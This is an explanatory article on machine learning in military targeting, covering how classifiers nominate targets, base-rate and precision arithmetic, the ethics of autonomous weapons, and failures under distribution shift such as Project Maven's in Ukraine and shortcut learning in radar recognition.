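# Machine learning in lethal targeting: reliability, and acting for the right reasons

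## Which part of a targeting decision does machine learning make?

Machine learning in lethal targeting is the use of programs trained on examples to help an armed force find, identify, choose or strike what it attacks. Most of these programs do one part of the work, such as picking vehicles out of drone video or translating an intercepted message, and an officer or another program acts on the result. A smaller group of weapons can go from detection to attack with no human approval in between. Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades, but software whose rules come from data instead of from an engineer is newer. The United States began bringing such software into targeting in 2017 with Project Maven.

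### From detection to damage assessment

The joint targeting doctrine of the US Department of Defense (2018) has six steps for carrying out an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (The department now also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it, so the 2018 edition is the last public one.

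In the find step, detection software might search drone video for an opposing force's pickup trucks with mounted heavy machine guns. It goes through the video frame by frame and draws a box around each patch that resembles the vehicles in its training images. Other software looks for change instead of objects. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute to show technology already in use, describes a fictional strike that begins with algorithms scanning satellite images and flagging twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. One tool for this is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large mismatch between the original and rebuilt images raises a flag. The flag means only that the place looks unusual. At the story's main site, a disused community centre,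 unmarked trucks would look unusual whether they carried weapons or food.

In the next step, the fix, operators turn more sensors on the truck to identify it and locate it exactly. They seek a positive identification. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, by the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez (2024), describes this as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. A learned classifier contributes a label, such as "armed pickup", and a score. US doctrine also allows other evidence, such as electronic emissions and friend-or-foe signals.

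Tracking software then links the box in one frame to the box in the next, using predicted motion and appearance, so that operators can follow the truck under trees and out again. If the track breaks, they usually have to fix the target again. A tracker that switches to a neighbouring truck is more dangerous than one that loses its target, because it transfers the first truck's confirmed identification to a vehicle nobody has identified.

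Most of the judgement falls in the step that the doctrine calls "target". Staff check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of protected sites. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people nearby, and someone with the authority approves or refuses the attack. AI tools also assist with this step. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists AI-assisted tasks that include ranking possible courses of action, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage. It stresses that no single algorithm turns raw data into a finished, approved target. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes the American system that grew out of Maven, in which models attach confidence scores to detections, the software recommends weapons and ranked options, and an officer reviews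 them.

Learned image recognition can steer a weapon in the last seconds of an engagement. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto its target), could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The operator flew it until the final dive. This kind of guidance keeps the weapon on the target a person chose but does not decide whether to hit it.

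RUSI's list of AI-assisted tasks also includes the last step, assessment. Under the Department of Defense doctrine, the first assessment establishes whether the weapon struck and roughly what damage it did. A strike that burns out a pickup counts as a hit whether or not the pickup ever carried a gun, so a record of successful hits is weak evidence that the targets were correctly identified.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described the whole arrangement in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as different types of algorithm chained together, each with its own flaws. In the Airwars story, for example, an automatic translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol that gives the analyst three minutes to review all the later evidence.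 A mistranslation would therefore put a false item in the file and leave less time to notice it. Hurry also increases automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### How a classifier turns an image into a nomination

A classifier is a program, trained on labelled examples, that assigns an input to a category and usually gives a score. To build one for armed trucks, people collect thousands of overhead images and label each one 1 (armed) or 0 (not armed). The program itself is a long formula with, typically, millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns the pixels of an image into a single number z, then squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

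p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training usually starts from weights that give useless scores for the task. For each image, the training procedure uses the score p to compute a penalty, which is −ln p if the truck is armed and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. For an armed truck, the penalty is about 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and about 2.30 if the score is 0.1. The procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

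The weights come to reflect whatever patterns separate the images labeled 1 from those labeled 0, and no one ever tells the program what a gun is. Viveros Álvarez likewise observes that target recommendation in general rests on similarities between the information at hand and the training data.

A score of 0.9 can be read as a probability if the classifier is calibrated at that level, meaning that about nine in ten images with scores close to 0.9 show armed trucks. Engineers can check this by collecting many such images, but the check covers only images like those in the sample, from that region and that camera, with the same mix of armed and unarmed trucks. On other images, a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the image shows an armed truck. US doctrine lets staff record a detection as "unknown" and keep looking, but a plain two-category classifier gives every object a score for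 "armed truck", even a tractor or a wrecked bus, unless its designers build in a way to abstain.

A threshold turns the score into a nomination. Suppose eight trucks drive through the valley. The four armed ones score 0.97, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.41, and the four unarmed ones 0.83, 0.66, 0.22 and 0.08. For simplicity, let every armed truck be a lawful target and every unarmed one not. The same classifier, looking at the same trucks, then produces quite different target lists:

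| Threshold | Trucks nominated | Armed | Unarmed | Armed trucks missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |

Precision is the share of nominated targets that are real ones. The unarmed trucks on the list are false positives, because they were labelled as targets but are not lawful ones. Training does not determine where the threshold for nominating a target should lie, so a person has to choose it. Raising it so that fewer people are wrongly marked for attack generally means missing more enemies.

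The same methods can be applied to people. In the Airwars story, software combines call records, social media and facial recognition data to rate from 1 to 10 how likely a resident is to belong to the opposing army. Anyone rated seven or above counts as a member. A 30-year-old man named Christo scores exactly seven, partly because about 30% of his Facebook connections belong to that army and his phone made six calls to its members in two weeks. A score of six would have excluded him, but at seven he gets the same label as a man who scored ten. The analyst, short of time, skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating.

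### Decision support, autonomous weapons and older defences

The software that rates Christo is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by its operator, even if a supervisor can stop it. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

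By these definitions, a munition that dives on a truck an operator picked is semi-autonomous. The same munition is an autonomous weapon if the operator sends it to search a valley for armed pickups and attack any it finds. The learned component could be identical in both cases, because the classification depends on how much a person has already decided.

That makes the border hard to draw in places. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether a lone tank nearby still belongs to the group the commander approved. Operators can also keep decisions that a weapon is able to make itself. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator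 still makes the final decision.

The retired US Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Others give this distinction less weight. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single category for any system that needs machine learning to function and takes part in decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. Viveros Álvarez thinks that decision support could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons do, because it can propose so many targets so quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and treats the entire chain as a weapon system. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon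 directive within 90 days. The distinction between support and control affects who is responsible and whether anyone has a chance to catch an error, but it doesn't affect whether the label "armed pickup" was correct.

Older automatic defences complicate the picture in another way. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026)

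 classes both as weapons that select and engage targets on their own, since no crew could react as fast as the machine. They are therefore autonomous weapons too. The Department of Defense nonetheless exempts supervised local defences against incoming attacks from the senior review that it requires for most other autonomous weapons, provided they fire at objects and not at people.

Such defences differ from a learned targeting system in how they recognise a target. Iron Dome relies on radar measurements such as an object's direction and speed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also contrast learned systems with the Harpy, an Israeli drone several decades old that homes in on enemy radar, and say its simple tracking functions make it predictable. An engineer can read a rule about speed and heading and work out which objects will set it off, including friendly aircraft that happen to fit, but nobody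 can do this by reading the millions of weights in a learned system.

### The rules of war

The law of war applies to an attack regardless of the software used. The rule of distinction requires that attacks be directed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

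Suppose the armed pickup parks beside a crowded clinic. It is still a military objective, and a classifier that looks only at the truck gives it the same score. But an attack that would have been lawful on the open road may now be disproportionate. Software can estimate how many people a given bomb would kill there, but judging proportionality also requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage. Under the 2018 doctrine, a decision to authorise such a strike will not rest solely on a mechanistic or numeric process.

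### The road under the truck

Now suppose that the armed trucks in the training images were on dirt tracks near the front, and the unarmed ones were on paved roads in a town. The track separates the two sets of images as well as the gun does, and it fills more of the picture. The finished classifier gives a truck on a dirt track a score of 0.94. The truck is armed, so the nomination is correct.

The classifier would score a farmer's pickup on the same track nearly as high, and it might miss an armed truck on the highway. Engineers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make the label true. The classifier will look excellent if they test it on more images from the same two places.

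Evaluating a targeting system means finding out how often it is right, which depends on where and on whom it is used, and whether it is right for the right reasons. High accuracy can hide a failure on the second question. Some philosophers take that question further than engineers do, arguing that even a classifier that had responded to the gun would not be acting on the reason that makes the attack permissible, because it does not understand what a gun is for.

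## How reliable would a targeting system have to be?

A targeting system that labels 95% of vehicles correctly can still produce a target list on which five entries in six are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not distinguish between errors that do very different harm. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags as targets, and the miss rate is the share of real targets that it fails to flag. An officer who knows only that the system has flagged a truck also needs to know the system's precision, the share of flags that are correct, to judge how likely the truck is to be a real target.

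### Why 95% accuracy can mean 16% precision

Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets. It detects 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 vehicles. Only 95 of the 590 vehicles it flags are lawful targets, so its precision is about 16%. Its accuracy is still 95%, since 9,500 of the 10,000 labels are correct. A program that labeled every vehicle harmless would be 99% accurate without finding any targets.

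The low precision comes from the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the system examines. With 99 harmless vehicles for every target, even a small error rate on the harmless ones swamps the correct detections. If b is the base rate, d the share of targets detected and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The same classifier would have a precision of 95% in an armoured column where half the vehicles are lawful targets, 68% where one vehicle in ten is a target, and about 2% where one in a thousand is. Engineers who test it on equal numbers of armed and unarmed trucks will therefore measure a precision of 95%, but an officer who uses it in the province will get 16%.

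Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 helps enormously. The system then flags about 10 harmless vehicles along with the 95 targets, and precision rises to about 91%. But an operator can't get there just by raising the threshold. Suppose the raw scores of targets and non-targets form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold gives the 95% and 5% of the example. Moving the threshold up from there has these effects:

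| False positive rate | Targets found | Targets missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 42 | 10 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 67 | 1 | 97% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the system misses 42 of the 100 targets. Keeping the detection rate at 95% would require a classifier that pushes the two curves further apart. Some of the missed trucks will go on to fire at soldiers or villagers, so whoever sets the threshold is deciding which people carry the risk.

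Human review can raise precision after the threshold is applied. If reviewers threw out nine in ten of the 495 wrong nominations and kept all the right ones, about 66% of the final list would be correct. They can do this only if they notice what the classifier missed and trust what they notice. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes how the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet in 1988. The crew had data that contradicted the icon, including the aircraft's size, but shot the airliner down anyway, killing 290 people.

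### The human baseline

Most arguments about the reliability a machine needs start from how often soldiers misidentify people without software. Crootof cites a finding that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, and credits it to experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents. The figure seems to come from work by Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) wrote that "about half the time" in Afghanistan, forces had attacked civilians in the belief that they were a valid target. But the more than 2,000 incidents come from several wars, including those in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, so the two figures describe different sets of events.

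Before that report, Lewis had already called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a lessons-learned paper for the US Joint Staff. He relied on a joint study that he had helped to carry out, the Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010). The three sources share an analyst and much of their data, so they are closer to one finding than to three. The finding was still important because commanders had assumed that civilians died mainly from being near a real target, and had designed their precautions accordingly.

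Lewis and Ilachinski describe two forms of misidentification. Soldiers may misread appearance or behaviour, such as a driver's failure to stop at a checkpoint, or they may attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or place.

The crew of an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz on October 3, 2015, mistaking it for an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its own staff. Investigators blamed human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, with fatigue contributing, according to CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region. The aircrew and the troops on the ground never realised that they were attacking a hospital. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* uses Kunduz as an example of how the usual study of activity at a site,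 which concentrates on threats, can lead people to see humanitarian workers as fighters.

A drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. CENTCOM later explained that intelligence reports had repeatedly linked a white Toyota Corolla to an expected attack. The military never tracked that car. Officers followed another Corolla for eight hours and mistook its driver's errands for preparations. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the supposed explosives were cans of water. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that an Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, among other failures. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody watching had noticed.

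The same arithmetic applied to the officers as to the classifier. If a thousand Corollas drive around a city and one of them carries a bomb, the chance that any given Corolla is carrying it is one in a thousand. Errors like this strike can also go missing from the statistics. The day after it, the Pentagon announced that it had removed an imminent threat, and without the later inquiries the strike would have counted as a success.

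None of this gives a human error rate to compare with the 16%. Lewis's "half" is the share of incidents harming civilians that involved misidentification. If a force carries out 1,000 strikes and 20 harm civilians, ten of them through misidentification, it has attacked misidentified civilians in 1% of its strikes. If 200 harm civilians, 100 of them through misidentification, the rate is 10%, but misidentification still accounts for half of the harmful strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend tracking harmful strikes as a share of all strikes. When CNA's analysts saw that rate rising in Afghanistan in January 2011, they alerted the headquarters there, which changed its operations, and the rate came back down.

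The human baseline changes, sometimes quickly. International forces caused 39% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2008 and 9% in 2012, after major American reforms, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), though that share also depends on how many civilians everyone else killed. The baseline also varies with the weapon. Common Dreams (2013) reported Lewis's finding that drone strikes in Afghanistan were "an order of magnitude" more likely to cause civilian casualties than conventional airpower, which President Obama had described as less precise.

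### Better than the average soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. According to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), he thinks that using such weapons is justified as long as fewer people die than if humans did the fighting, and that machines will probably achieve this.

Arkin is optimistic partly because a machine can wait. A soldier who pauses to see whether a man is holding a rifle or a shovel may get shot, whereas a robot that pauses risks only hardware. Its commanders can therefore demand more certainty before it fires, which means working near the bottom row of the table above. Waiting can save lives. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road, apparently planting a bomb, and flew round for another look and found that they were children. But that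 crew was human, and the pilots of remotely controlled drones are in no danger either. The people who followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours were not short of time or afraid for their own lives in the way an infantryman is. This part of Arkin's argument is therefore stronger when robots are compared with infantry than when they are compared with remotely controlled drones.

Arkin's standard also leaves open which humans to compare with. A system that did better than the forces of 2008 might do worse than those of 2012. Comparing errors per attack isn't enough either, because his test concerns total deaths and software can multiply the number of attacks. If human teams make 50 attacks a month and get 10% wrong, they make five wrongful attacks. A system that makes 1,000 attacks a month and gets only 5% wrong makes 50 wrongful ones.

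The philosopher Erich Riesen defends a lower standard in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He thinks an autonomous weapon need only follow the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system, because it would spare soldiers the danger, trauma and guilt of killing. These benefits are real, but they go to the soldiers. Civilians on the other side would gain nothing from a weapon that only matches the drone it replaces, and they would bear the consequences if its makers had overestimated its reliability.

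### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller, also philosophers, defend autonomous weapons too, but they reject the idea that a lower death toll is enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so that 40 will probably die. Lenman compares policies E and F below, and Simpson and Müller add G and H:

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
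|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times more likely to die than before. Lenman concludes that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions aimed at protecting each person affected, and must be able to justify the result to each of them. G meets this standard because it makes everyone safer than before, though not equally, and H would be fairer still.

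Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G, because the side that uses them removes its soldiers from danger and the other side's civilians face less risk than an all-human army would have posed. Equal shares, as in H, are impossible because machines will always protect their owners' soldiers more than the people around the target. From this they derive two conditions. The risk to those civilians must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible.

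They call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level, adapting an engineering term. A bridge must carry certain loads and survive certain floods, and if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. As an illustration, they imagine a permissible weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Among the 10,000 vehicles, with 95% of targets detected, that would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly 500 times better than the classifier in the first example. (Just showing that a system errs so rarely would take a great many trials.)

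In 2015 they thought it feasible that within a decade machines could identify pickup trucks with mounted guns in areas where Islamic State operated. Restricting a weapon to such an area should raise the base rate of real targets, and therefore the weapon's precision. They are more confident about undersea and air-to-air combat, where there are few civilians.

The comparison with an all-human force is the hardest part of Simpson and Müller's test to apply, because a government with only human soldiers might not have gone to war. If a government attacks only because the weapons keep its own soldiers safe, civilians would otherwise have been at peace, so the weapons have increased their risk. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the serious objection that such weapons may make war too easy to start, and say that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for just use.

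### Can any error rate be enough?

Some critics would reject even a flawless classifier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes, because its designers built it to act in ways they cannot predict, its commander does not control its choices, and punishing a machine is pointless. Simpson and Müller reply that adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow, and that the children's limited competence is part of what makes arming them wrong. They say the same of people who deploy nearly autonomous weapons. This is a good answer to Sparrow, although on their own account a civilian's death that falls outside the tolerance level may be nobody's fault.

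Sparrow also draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that anything we intentionally do to a person should express an attitude toward them. On this view, using a weapon without attitudes against someone would be disrespectful however rarely it erred. Simpson and Müller answer that convention largely settles what counts as disrespect, and that people no longer think of artillery as an insult to its victims. They expect robots to become just as familiar. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so familiarity alone does not answer the objection.

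If misidentification caused half of the harmful incidents in Afghanistan, a perfect classifier would not have prevented most of the other half, in which civilians were hurt near a real target. Usually nobody had expected the civilians to be there. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest using AI to watch for people who wander into the target area and for symbols such as the red cross, and to warn the operator. A 5% false positive rate might be acceptable for these warnings, because a false alarm usually causes a delay, while a false nomination can kill someone.

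### One model, many copies

An average error rate also doesn't show how the risk of error is distributed. Suppose 1,000 farmers drive past an army's observation posts one morning, each passing one post, and the army wrongly flags 5% of them. If a different crew judges at each post and their mistakes are unrelated, every farmer runs roughly a 5% risk. If all the posts instead use the same classifier, which mistakes irrigation pipes for gun barrels, the average is still 5%, but the classifier flags the 50 farmers who are carrying pipes and none of the other 950.

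Checking the classifier's decisions with a second copy of it wouldn't help, either. Two unrelated crews would both wrongly flag the same farmer only about once in 400 cases, so requiring both to agree would cut the 50 errors to two or three. Two copies of the classifier would give the same output for the same pipes, so all 50 errors would remain.

A system that makes fewer errors on average can even leave some people much worse off. If the classifier flagged only 25 pipe-carriers, it would halve the crews' errors and do better than the average soldier. But the risk to those 25 farmers would rise from 5% to certainty, which is the pattern of policy F. Applying Simpson and Müller's first condition to civilians as a single group would miss this. Lenman's principle, which they accept, requires looking at the pipe-carriers separately.

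Human errors are related to some degree in practice. The reports about a Corolla primed everyone who read them, and at Kunduz the ground commander and the aircrew shared the same false belief. Lewis and Ilachinski mention troops using green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Civilians took green to mean "go", and soldiers fired on them. Still, soldiers differ from one another more than copies of a program do.

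Once someone finds the fault, engineers can correct every copy of the system with one update. Correcting soldiers is slower. The 2010 study found that troops in Afghanistan often misunderstood a new directive on the use of force, and that some mid-level commanders added restrictions of their own. A system's fault is harder to find than to correct. Simpson and Müller compare such weapons to medicines, which regulators approve by type and must judge by their effects across many users, because one bad reaction proves little.

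Shared errors can also occur all at once. Unrelated crews would flag between about 36 and 64 of the 1,000 farmers on most mornings. A shared classifier that fails only when a low sun throws long shadows from roof racks might flag nobody on nineteen mornings and all 1,000 on the twentieth. Its average error rate would still be 5%, but a trial on the first nineteen mornings would have found no errors.

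## Why do accurate classifiers fail when conditions change?

The shared classifier that failed on the twentieth morning had passed its trial because the trial never included a low sun. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can come from a new landscape, a new camera or a vehicle missing from the training images. It can also build up slowly in one place. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a war. Such changes can greatly reduce accuracy, and the classifier's scores may not reflect the drop.

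### What training optimises

The average penalty that training lowers covers only the n images in the training set:

average penalty = (1/n) × (penalty on image 1 + … + penalty on image n)

This sum leaves out images from anywhere else, so the classifier could give them any score without raising the penalty. Whether those scores are sensible depends on whether the patterns that lowered the penalty in training still hold in the new place.

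Take the trucks on dirt tracks again. Suppose engineers have 1,000 labelled images, half of them of armed trucks. In this valley 98% of the armed trucks are on dirt tracks and 98% of the unarmed ones are on paved roads. The gun covers only a few pixels, and shade or a tarpaulin hides it so often that a rule based on the gun alone would get 95% of the images right. Compare the two rules here and in a province where both kinds of truck use both kinds of road equally:

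| Rule | Accuracy in the valley | Accuracy in the other province |
|---|---|---|
| A truck on a dirt track is armed | 98% | 50% |
| A truck with a visible gun is armed | 95% | 95% |

Training would favour the track, because it predicts the label better in the images that count. A real network would probably combine the two cues, but it would still rely on the road surface.

Engineers commonly test a classifier by splitting one collection of images at random into a part for training and a part for testing, as Colijn and Podar describe. This catches memorisation, since a program that had merely stored the training images would do badly on the rest. It does not catch a classifier that relies on the dirt track, because a random split puts tracks and roads in both parts in similar proportions, and the test images come from the same flights and the same camera. In drone video, a test image may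 even be the next frame after a training image. The track rule would therefore score 98% on the test and the gun rule 95%, and an engineer who relied on the test would pick the wrong rule.

The test result is still a fair estimate of accuracy on more images from the valley. Applying it to the other province assumes that the same features accompany guns there, and testing that assumption requires images from that province.

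### Missiles from overhead

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described a test in which an experimental US Air Force program failed after a change of this sort. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was correct about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

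The change that Defense One called a subtle tweak involved the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all at once, so its account doesn't show which of them caused the errors. It also doesn't specify whether the errors were missed missiles or false alarms. The story shows that a target recognition program could fail badly in 2021 and still score itself highly, but not how common that was, and the program is now five years old.

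A newer experiment tests the effect of viewing angle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The images came from a public collection introduced by *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). A drone had taken them over five kinds of terrain, with its radar pointing 15°, 30°, 45° or 60° below the horizontal. Every network got the same number of training images. Those trained at a single angle named 83% to 89% of vehicles correctly at that angle. When networks were tested at angles they hadn't been trained on, average accuracy was 57% if the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

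Training at 15° and testing at 60° is the closest match to the Air Force's change from an oblique to a near-vertical view. Accuracy was 22%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Adding a second or third training angle did not help, because the total number of images was fixed and each extra angle left fewer images at the angle that mattered most. Shaya acknowledges that the result might differ with far more data at each angle.

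### Maven in the jungle and the snow

Project Maven has been through several changes of this kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, says Maven's early training data came from the Middle East, specifically from American operations in Afghanistan. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that its detection software became good enough in desert conditions and then failed in the Philippines. Accuracy dropped to 30% or lower there, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software could not recognise tanks, tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, or pick out objects in snow.

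The figures for tanks that Bloomberg published in 2024 are a little more favourable. According to York's (2024) summary for the Kyiv Independent, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the same 84% and 60% but for "objects" in general.

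The comparison is limited. Neither summary includes how often Maven labelled something else as a tank, so its precision can't be calculated from these numbers. The summaries also lack a figure for the soldiers in snow. A white-covered tank is harder for anyone to find, and that difficulty, rather than Maven's training data, may explain part of its drop.

After those failures, the Americans also collected satellite images of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv and had the contractors retrain their algorithms, sometimes overnight, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Scores began to recover. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that by May 2022, about three months into the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing on the locations of possible targets. So retraining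 can work fairly fast, but it starts only once people have noticed the failure and collected labelled images from the new place, and Manson pointed out that the opening days of a war are when armed forces most want the speed AI is meant to provide.

Preparing in advance is harder. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels and train software to recognise them. The software picked out a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking.

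### The tank story

Lecturers have long explained shortcuts with a story in which an army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on the test photographs but fails on new ones. All the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back decades, finds that they differ on the country, the decade, the number of photographs and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or the way a lab had developed the film. None of them leads back to a report of the experiment. The story most likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in the early 1960s about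 a network that detected tanks and suggesting to the speaker that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who reported no such failure in their 1964 paper. They processed their aerial photographs with an operation that removes absolute brightness, which would have removed the clue Fredkin was worried about. The US Army then classified their final reports, so no later publication could correct the rumour.

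Another favourite example is a network that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it badly on purpose in 2016 to find out whether people would spot the problem. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a more convincing account of a network learning the wrong feature by accident. A friend had trained an early network to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students, and Minsky noticed that the notes in one corner of each page were enough to separate the two sets. The friend checked and agreed that the network was using those notes.

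*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that modern networks are much less likely to fall for a shortcut as crude as brightness. Engineers now standardise the brightness of images before training and add randomly brightened, cropped and recoloured copies, so brightness stops predicting the label. They also tend to start from a network already trained on a million or more photographs, which are too varied for any single shortcut to keep working. This is a good argument about brightness and any other shortcut that engineers anticipate, but the radar studies concern a shortcut that has persisted even though researchers have known about it for twenty years.

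### Naming a vehicle from the ground around it

For most of the past three decades, researchers have tested radar target recognition on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US military released in the 1990s. Neural networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly. But as early as 2004, researchers warned that programs could score well on MSTAR by matching the ground around each vehicle, because it was the same in the training and test images.

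Shaya repeated this check with a modern network, blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to leave a thin frame of ground with no vehicle in it. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that although the scenes are all flat grassland, the height, density and water content of the vegetation can alter the radar echo. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of field, a classifier could identify the vehicle from the vegetation alone. The records that could confirm whether the vehicles were placed this way are not public.

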